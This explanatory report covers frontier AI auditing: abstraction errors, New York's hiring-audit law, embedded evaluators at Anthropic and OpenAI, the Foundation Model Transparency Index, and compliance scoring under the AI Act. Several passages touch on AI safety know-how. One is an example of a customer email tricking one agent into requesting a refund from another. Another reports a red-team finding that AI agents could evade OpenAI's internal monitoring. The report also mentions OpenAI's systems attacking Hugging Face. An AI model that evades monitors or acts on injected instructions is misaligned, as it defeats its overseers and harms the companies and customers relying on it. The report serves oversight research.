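An auditor who receives 200 test logs can find a miscount in them, but she can't tell whether the company deleted a 201st unless she has an independent record of every test. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch errors and some clumsy lies, but only AAL-4 could rule out material deception. Every audit of a frontier developer today therefore depends to some extent on the developer's honesty.

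### Right about the part, wrong about the whole

An honest company and a careful auditor can still mislead readers if the audit examines too little. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds. In each, someone treats a part, or a simplified picture, as if it were enough to judge the whole.

Portfolio blindness means judging a company by one of its products. An auditor might find good safeguards on a public chatbot while the company's own engineers use a more capable, unreleased model with fewer restrictions.

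A correct conclusion can go out of date when settings change after the review (configuration drift). Brundage and colleagues suggest thorough periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, and automated monitoring for things that change every week. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Suppose one of the retailer's agents reads customers' emails but can't make payments, and another makes payments but accepts instructions only from inside the company. Each passes its own test, but when the retailer connects them, a customer can write an email that gets the first agent to request a refund from the second.

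Security boundaries are mismatched when an audit covers fewer systems than an attacker could target. For example, an auditor may confirm that nobody can steal a model from the servers that handle customer requests, while a copy of the same model sits on a poorly protected research machine.

Brundage and colleagues favour auditing the whole organisation, including its hardware and decision-making. That costs more and takes longer than a narrow audit. They accept that one audit can be narrow as long as other audits cover the rest, but a reader then needs to know which other audits exist.

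### New York's hiring audits

New York City's experience shows that an audit law can produce very little information. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer can't use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them.

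The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is:

24% / 30% = 0.8

The auditor does the same for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met the audit requirement, although it might lose a case under discrimination law. The law also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the people the tool picks turn out to be good at the job.

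For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check what 391 employers had posted. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer with no report may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

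*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) is an audit of the city department that enforces the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. One company could account for several instances, and none had been proved, but these caveats don't fully explain the gap. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, staff misrouted 75% of them.

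Complaints were unlikely to work well here, because a candidate who gets no notice doesn't know that a tool has scored her. The city could learn more by making every large employer state publicly whether it uses such a tool. An inspector could then check whether an employer's "no" was true.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, which is more than any law requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but can show it to evaluators who then publish reasoned conclusions.

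EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto publication. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture but gives them less access than it gives METR.

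OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
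| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can still publish | Whether its findings depended on redacted material | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

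Four months is a large improvement on the three days Apollo had to test GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its own limits essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

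Critics consider the programme too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. That conclusion seems right, since two of the assessors describe their own access as limited.

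Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it gives OpenAI a good deal of control over the kind of evidence that best reveals what an auditor can't see.

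OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, because its principles for them include time to fix the problems they find, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense when the finding is a way around a safeguard, because criminals could copy it. There is much less reason to delay a finding that the company skipped a test it had promised to run.

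These arrangements have already produced results that outsiders could not have got. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week exercise by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) when the exercise began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

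METR studied how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust, but they know that evidence is missing, which they wouldn't if the company had left it out of its own report without saying so.

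### When the audited company pays

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron, which had hidden huge debts, collapsed the next year.

The best evidence on this problem comes from an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid the fee from a central fund and had someone recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because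 the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered most, but it gives strong reason to doubt that professional ethics alone will keep auditors honest.

Brundage and colleagues recommend similar measures for AI. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't choose a lenient one, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The researchers also recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could take away a bad auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the PCAOB, which the United States set up after Enron to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

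METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. Both organizations depend on the companies for access and computing power. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

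Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to show it anything, the way a regulator can force a bank. But METR's record on independent judgement is better than Gyges suggests, because it has reported a view that an evaluator who only wanted to please Anthropic would have left out. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

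Accenture's position is more awkward because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially. American rules generally bar a financial auditor from having that kind of business relationship with a client.

### What internal audit can do

Companies can also use an internal audit department, which examines how the company manages risk and reports directly to the board. ISO and IEC would call this a first-party check, so it can't replace an outside one, but its advantage is greater access to information. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, say internal auditors should be able to see any information in the company all year round. By contrast, Transluce has six weeks and a list of approved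 material.

Gomez and colleagues compare three things that internal auditors could examine. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they are expensive, slow down releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay valid longer and need less specialised staff. Governance audits, which check things like who can overrule a decision to delay a release, are the cheapest and stay valid longest.

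A yearly audit cycle would be too slow for the models. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of one major release about every 110 days. They suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies, and having a chief auditor on staff who brings in outside specialists. Staff auditors reduce the risk of leaks, but outsiders find it easier to criticise management.

Before Anthropic published its Risk Report, an internal auditor could easily have found the missing answer that the company counted as a "no". The public would then have had a better report but probably never have heard about the mistake, because internal auditors write for the board. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any outside assurance of frontier developers yet covers governance across the whole company, so for now internal audit may be the only check on some governance decisions.

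### Cost, secrecy and ticking boxes

Audits aren't always worth the money. The retailer expected to lose $20,000 per million requests if its server check worked and $200,000 if it didn't. If an audit costs $30,000 and would certainly reveal a broken check in time to prevent the extra $180,000 loss, it pays for itself only when the chance of a broken check is above one in six:

$30,000 / $180,000 = 16.7%

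The same calculation is misleading for frontier developers. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the losses fall on people who never dealt with the company. The company will therefore tend to buy less auditing than the public needs, which is a good argument for laws like the one in Illinois.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. Anthropic said it had redacted information that could speed up other developers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full METR report, and Anthropic declined. In his letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The risk of helping competitors justifies keeping evidence from the public, but it is a weak reason for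 keeping it from a legislature that can read it in private.

Audits may become box-ticking, with auditors checking whatever is easiest to check. New York's auditors, for example, only calculate a ratio. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to change the scope when they find something unexpected. That would help, but auditors would need to know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that they do for the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and companies rarely make standardised claims about it that anyone could cleanly verify.

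Her objection applies to some claims more than others. An auditor can check a claim as precise as "We monitor every reinforcement learning run" against the logs and give an opinion. "The risk of catastrophe is very low" is too imprecise for that, because two competent auditors with the same evidence could reasonably disagree. An outside expert can still find mistakes in such claims, add evidence and give their own view, as METR did when it reviewed the February Risk Report, but readers shouldn't give that view the weight of an audit opinion on a set of accounts.

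## What do published transparency scores measure?

Buyers who want to compare developers can also turn to published scores, which research and campaign groups produce by reading the companies' documents. The main example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team based largely at Stanford started in 2023. (A foundation model is much the same thing as a general-purpose model.)

### One hundred questions, one point each

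The index has 100 indicators. Each is a question about what a company has made public, and is worth one point or none. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), divides the indicators into three domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | What went into the model | What are the five largest sources of licensed data? |
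| Model | 30 | The model, its risks and its release | Did the developer evaluate risks before release and publish the results at release? |
| Downstream | 36 | Use of the model and its effects | How many people use the main products built on it each month? |

Every indicator comes with notes on what counts and an example of an answer that earns the point. In earlier editions, an answer as broad as "text generation" could earn a company the point for describing its model's capabilities. Since 2025, companies have had to list the capabilities they specifically worked on in post-training, the later stages of training.

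The content of a company's answer doesn't affect its score. IBM disclosed that its Granite model cost about $10 million, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, said its own model cost $7–8 million. Each company got one point, and would have got the same for a figure a hundred times higher.

A company can get a point for information it doesn't have if it admits this and names who does. This is fair to a developer that rents its computers and doesn't know how much electricity they used. But it may also explain why Writer got full marks for usage data even though no company in the index gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model.

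### How the researchers arrive at a score

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report on every indicator and had four weeks to do so. Six others didn't agree, but the researchers thought them too important to leave out and wrote their reports from public sources, using an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. The other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, got no score. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer.

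Two researchers then scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its draft score and had a week to reply, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. The final score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the process.

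### The 2025 results

The mean score was 40.69 out of 100.

| Company | Score | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | Researchers |
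| Midjourney | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | Researchers |

(One passage in the paper puts Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but the published mean works only with 46 and 31.)

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points. They did little better on usage data (25%), computing (26%) and the model's impact (29%). They did best on safeguards for people who build on the model (75%) and on release and acceptable use (69% each). All 13 companies published terms of use and a change log.

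The companies mostly disclosed what it was in their interest to disclose. Terms of use help a company in court, whereas details of its training data could help someone suing it over copyright. Twelve companies published tests of what their model can do, but only four published risk evaluations done before release. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much any overlap raised the test scores.

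Wan and colleagues argue from IBM's score of 95 that secrecy is largely a choice, because IBM works in the same industry as the other companies. The argument is partly convincing, but a company that has spent billions on a leading model has more to lose by publishing how it was built than IBM has with a $10 million one. Google gave roughly this reason for withholding its computing figures, saying they could reveal trade secrets to competitors. A company's customers probably affect its score too. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A bank that puts a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask where the training data came from.

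The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Companies can use their reports to publish information that outside researchers could never have found. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points.

The companies that declined may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the one between 54 and 25, which suggests that writing the report accounts for much of the larger gap. If so, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may be larger than the table shows, because OpenAI wrote its own report and Anthropic only commented on the researchers' version.

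### Did transparency really fall by 17 points?

The mean transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the results, makes this fall its headline. Transparency may have declined, but the size of the fall is not reliable because a lot changed between the two editions.

The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. They adapted 36, often to make them stricter, and added 55 new ones. A company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points.

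The two editions also scored different sets of companies. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the mean. The nine companies in both editions lost only about six points on average, but their results varied widely. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

Among those nine, Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers also switched from scoring a Mistral model that anyone could download in 2024 to scoring a closed one in 2025.

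The best evidence of a decline in disclosure comes from individual answers. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In 2025, neither company gave that information. These cases don't show how much the whole industry changed.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, since it was still the newest on the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), in July 2026. Scores on training data may well rise in the next edition, because the researchers have aligned their indicators with the template for the training-content summaries that the EU requires. Such a rise would be due more to the law than to developers becoming more willing to be open.

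### How xAI came last and near the top

In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues published scores for 50 models in their AI Transparency Atlas. xAI was among the leaders, at about 80%, together with Microsoft and Anthropic, but it had tied for last place in the Foundation Model Transparency Index with 14 out of 100.

The Atlas team's software searches the web for public documents on each topic in its framework. Three language models read what it finds and label the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. The team then weights the topics:

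| Section of the Atlas | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% |
| Critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks | 20% |
| Model details | 15% |
| Training data | 15% |
| Intended use | 10% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% |
| Hardware, software and energy | 5% |
| Risk mitigations | 4% |

These weights explain much of the difference. Suppose a developer documents everything on this list in detail except its training data and its hardware, software and energy use. Its score would be:

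100% − 15% − 5% = 80%

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives up to 34 upstream points for disclosing how a model was built. It gives up to 12 more for usage and impact, which the Atlas doesn't cover. xAI got at most three of the 34 and none of the 12. Safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of the Atlas score, while the index has only ten indicators on the model's risks and mitigations.

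The two teams also looked at different documents. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, which was xAI's main model in May 2025. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the model card for Grok 4.1, which xAI published that November. The card concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. These subjects carry heavy weight in the Atlas, and xAI may have documented them better by then.

Finally, language models may score more generously than human experts. For five of the six companies it was used on, Wan and colleagues' AI agent missed less information than the researchers did. But it also returned passages that only looked relevant, which an expert had to remove. In the Atlas, language models also judge which passages are relevant, and Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison of the models' labels with human ones.

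Both results could be correct, because xAI may publish a fair amount about its safety tests and almost nothing about its data, computing or users. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the safer source for judging a single company, because two people checked every point and the company had a chance to object. The Atlas is more useful for finding gaps across many models. For example, it assigns four points per model to documentation of deceptive behaviour, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available points.

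Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies could write documents to suit the scoring weights. They expect that asking for specific details will limit this, but it is hard to check with a language model whether those details are true.

### Grading what companies do

Some groups also judge companies' conduct. The *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. It uses evidence up to 3 June and was still the current edition on the institute's home page in early December.

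Some of its indicators cover disclosure, such as whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models). Others cover results on safety benchmarks, protection for whistleblowers, military work and plans for controlling future systems. A panel of seven experts reads the evidence and grades each company from A to F in the domains they know best. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

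Anthropic scored highest with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future AI, no company scored above a D+.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding. A score that measures only transparency could not reflect these changes at all. One indicator in the Foundation Model Transparency Index is whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, so a company that openly replaces a strict threshold with a loose one keeps the point.

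Outsiders can't work out exactly why a company's conduct earned a D instead of a C, because the experts' individual grades are confidential and the weights aren't fixed. Some indicators also measure agreement with a policy, such as whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could have good safeguards and still think a ban is a mistake. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which only five of the nine did.

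The evidence also comes mostly from what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute admits that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about its practices, so a company could get an F for either reason.

The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition whose members include AI companies, examines how well 13 providers document what happens after release. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 documents for it. They rated progress on four practices, separately for the leading organisations and for everyone else, but did not rank companies.

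| Practice | Leaders | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on usage | Significant | Limited or moderate (two tables in the report disagree) |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

Pratt and Tanjaya conclude that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. This conclusion is more useful to a regulator than a league table because it identifies the missing information, though it is less useful to a buyer choosing between two suppliers.

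### What a buyer can conclude from a score

Within one edition of one index, scores are a reasonable way to compare how much companies disclose. The 2025 results show, for example, that IBM publishes far more about its training data than OpenAI does. Small differences mean little, because the scorers initially disagreed on about 11 indicators per company. Google's 41 to Amazon's 39 is not a good reason for a buyer to choose Google.

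A high score doesn't show that the disclosures are true. Wan and colleagues' scorers judge whether an answer gives the required information, but they can't check the $10 million figure against IBM's accounts. The Future of Life Institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation.

A transparency score also doesn't show that a model is safe. IBM earned a point for publishing its risk evaluation, which included a score of 0.81 for avoiding leaks of personal information (higher is better), but it would have earned the same point if that score had been 0.31.

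Published transparency scores don't measure legal compliance. A company could comply fully with the AI Act and still get a low score, because much of the documentation the Act requires is confidential. It could also score well while breaking the law, since a company that listed pirated books among its five largest data sources would still earn the point for naming them.

### Do scores make companies disclose more?

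There is fairly good evidence that transparency scores lead participating companies to disclose more. In 2024, when the researchers first asked companies to write their own reports for the index, the companies revealed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models. It's hard to see what else could have caused these disclosures, since companies made them in reports written for the index.

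The average gain of 9.71 points during the 2025 response period supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, because some of the gain came from companies clarifying earlier answers and a little came from the researchers applying their criteria more consistently.

Wan and colleagues also give the example of protection against model theft, which many American developers had promised the Biden administration. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that made the promise had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they were keeping it. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some of them because of the index. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different groups of companies.

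These effects may not last. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. OpenAI took part in both years but still withdrew information it had previously disclosed. A bad score embarrasses a company for a few days, which may matter less to it than the risk of a lawsuit over training data.

Customers and regulators probably put more pressure on developers than a published score does. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which includes interviews with developers, finds that they often give disclosure about social impact a low priority unless it helps sell the product or satisfy a regulation. An index could therefore achieve more if large buyers used its questions in their contracts. For example, a bank that wants to know where a model's training data came from could copy the relevant indicators into its tender and refuse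 to buy from any supplier that leaves them blank.

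## What can a compliance score show, and what does it hide?

A compliance score rates how well an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets a law or standard, whereas published transparency scores count what a company discloses. Companies can now get a compliance score within minutes from an online questionnaire or a language model. Turning a legal requirement into a score takes six steps, and someone has to make a judgement at each one.

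### From a requirement to a number

Suppose the loan-scoring firm wants to rate itself on the AI Act's requirement for human oversight.

| Step | The firm's choice | Another possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Loan officers must catch wrong scores in practice | Loan officers must have a way to override a score |
| Indicator | The share of planted errors that officers correct | Whether the screen has an override button |
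| Evidence | A trial in which officers correct 30 of 50 errors | A screenshot |
| Rating | 60 out of 100 | 100 out of 100 |
| Weight | One-tenth of the total | One-fifth of the total |
| Total | Adds 6 points of a possible 10 | Adds 20 points of a possible 20 |

The system is the same in both columns. The right-hand reading is weak, but the firm could defend it because legal language is broad. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) notes that such texts deliberately leave room for judges' discretion. Anyone who turns the law into a score has to choose an interpretation before any judge has ruled on it.

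The rating step also puts different things on one scale. A 60 for oversight means officers caught 60% of the errors, while a 60 for documentation might mean six of ten sections are complete. Adding the two scores treats ten points for oversight as worth the same as ten points for documentation, which nobody has established.

### How an average hides a weak result

Suppose two systems are rated on documentation, testing and critical risk, and higher scores are better on all three. System A scores 100, 90 and 40, and System B scores 70, 75 and 80.

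| Way of combining the ratings | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| Average with double weight on critical risk | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Geometric mean | 71.1 | 74.9 |
| Lowest rating | 40 | 70 |
| Gate: at least 60 on everything | Fails | Passes |

A wins only on the simple average, because its excellent paperwork makes up for its poor result on critical risk. This is the compensation problem. The result also depends on a small choice of weight. A leads B by 30 points on documentation and 15 on testing, and trails by 40 on critical risk. If critical risk counts w times as much as each of the others, the two systems tie when:

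30 + 15 = 40w, so w = 1.125

Anyone who thinks critical risk matters even 13% more than documentation should therefore prefer B.

The geometric mean multiplies the three ratings and takes the cube root:

(100 × 90 × 40)^(1/3) = 71.1

The geometric mean penalises uneven results. If A's makers raise its score of 40 to 50, or its score of 90 to 100, the ordinary average rises by 3.3 points either way. The geometric mean rises by 5.5 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so it gives them more reason to fix the worst problem. But high scores can still partly make up for a low one. A system with scores of 100, 100 and 45 would get 76.6 and beat B.

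A gate doesn't let a high score on one item offset a low score on another, because the system has to reach a minimum on every item. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for approving high-risk AI, uses gates so that high accuracy can't make up for a lack of control. But the result depends on where the minimum is set. At 35 both systems would pass, and at 75 both would fail. Gates also hide differences among the systems that pass. With a minimum of 60, a system that scores 61 on every item gets the same result as one that scores 100 on every item. For a buyer, it usually makes sense to set a minimum for each item that matters and compare averages only among the systems that pass.

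### Why one unmet duty is a breach

Legal duties are usually conjunctive, meaning that a firm must meet all of them. The AI Act, for example, requires a provider of a high-risk system to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight. If the loan-scoring firm meets 19 of 20 duties, its score might be 95%, but it has still broken the law.

Full compliance is therefore much less likely than the score for a typical duty suggests. Suppose a firm has 20 duties and a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it meets all of them is:

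0.95^20 = 36%

To have a 90% chance of full compliance, the firm would need a 99.5% chance of meeting each duty. This assumes that failures are independent, but in practice a careless firm tends to fail several duties at once. If a firm met each duty 95% of the time and all its failures occurred together, its chance of full compliance would be 95%. If it instead always failed exactly one duty, with each equally likely to be the one, the chance would be zero. A list of average pass rates can't distinguish between these two cases.

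The law uses words such as "appropriate" that let a provider weigh costs against risks within a single duty, and regulators can consider how serious a breach is before they fine anyone. Leaving the date off a declaration and doing no testing at all are both breaches, but a sensible regulator would treat them differently. A bare verdict of "non-compliant" therefore also hides information, and a reader needs to see which duties the provider failed to meet.

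### COMPL-AI: from legal principles to benchmarks

The best-documented attempt to score language models against the AI Act is COMPL-AI, from researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. Guldimann and colleagues derived technical requirements from the Act's articles and six ethical principles in its preamble, then matched these requirements with existing benchmarks. For robustness, for example, they measured how much worse a model did on a knowledge test when the questions contained spelling mistakes or dialect. They convert each result to a number from 0 to 1, and the overall score is a simple average.

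In 2024 they tested 12 models, whose overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. All 12 scored 0 on traceability, which concerns the Act's duty to mark AI-generated text so that machines can detect it. That duty didn't apply yet, but it does now. Traceability is one of four scored requirements under transparency, which is one of five scored principles, so its weight is:

1/4 × 1/5 = 5%

A complete failure on a legal duty therefore lowered each model's overall score by at most 0.05. Guldimann and colleagues justify the simple average by noting that the Act doesn't rank its requirements. This is a good reason to weight the requirements equally if they have to be averaged, but it doesn't show that success on one can make up for failure on another.

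Even with equal weights, someone has to decide what to weight equally. Guldimann and colleagues published one average over the principles and another over the technical requirements beneath them, and two models change places:

| | Average over 5 principles | Average over 11 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Much of the difference comes from a test of whether a model's answers make clear that it is an AI. Yi scored 0.36 on it and Mixtral 0.89. The test counts for 5% of the average over principles but 9% of the average over requirements.

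Several important requirements have no usable test:

| Requirement | Why the score says little or nothing about it |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | It concerns the whole system and the people around it, not the model alone |
| Corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) | It has no clear technical definition |
| Explainability | No rigorous method exists for measuring it in language models |
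| Suitability of training data | A test exists, but the developers hadn't released the data |
| User privacy | Every model scored 1, because the test couldn't detect memorised personal data in any of them |

Other tests measure something narrower than the law requires. The Act requires deployers to be able to interpret a system's output. COMPL-AI instead measures calibration, which is whether a model that is 80% sure is right 80% of the time. A loan officer could have a perfectly calibrated score and still not know why the applicant got it. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of how well popular benchmarks match the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, describes a wider version of this problem, in which the law calls for broad risk assessments but most benchmarks measure performance.

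Guldimann and colleagues did not compare their scores with lawyers' judgements. They acknowledge that they can't draw firm conclusions about compliance from the results until official standards exist. They also judged that none of the 12 models fully complied, including one with an overall score of 0.84, mainly because developers disclosed too little about training.

Publicity about the scores has been less careful. INSAIT announced its later tests of DeepSeek's models under a headline about "EU AI regulatory flaws", and described the models' low rate of toxic answers as an important aspect of compliance with the Act. The tests are useful evidence about the models, but a benchmark result alone can't establish a breach of the Act.

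### Scores built on the company's own answers

*Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) proposes a machine-readable form for the AI project as a whole and one for each of its datasets and models. The people who know each part best fill in the forms, mostly with yes-or-no answers. A program then applies if-then rules to the answers, without using benchmarks, to predict whether the whole project complies with the AI Act.

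The rules suit the law better than an average does, because a program can treat any unmet duty as a failure. They can also cover how a system's parts are combined. A dataset that is acceptable in a spam filter may have to meet strict requirements when a bank uses it in a high-risk system. The program can repeat the analysis whenever a developer replaces a dataset.

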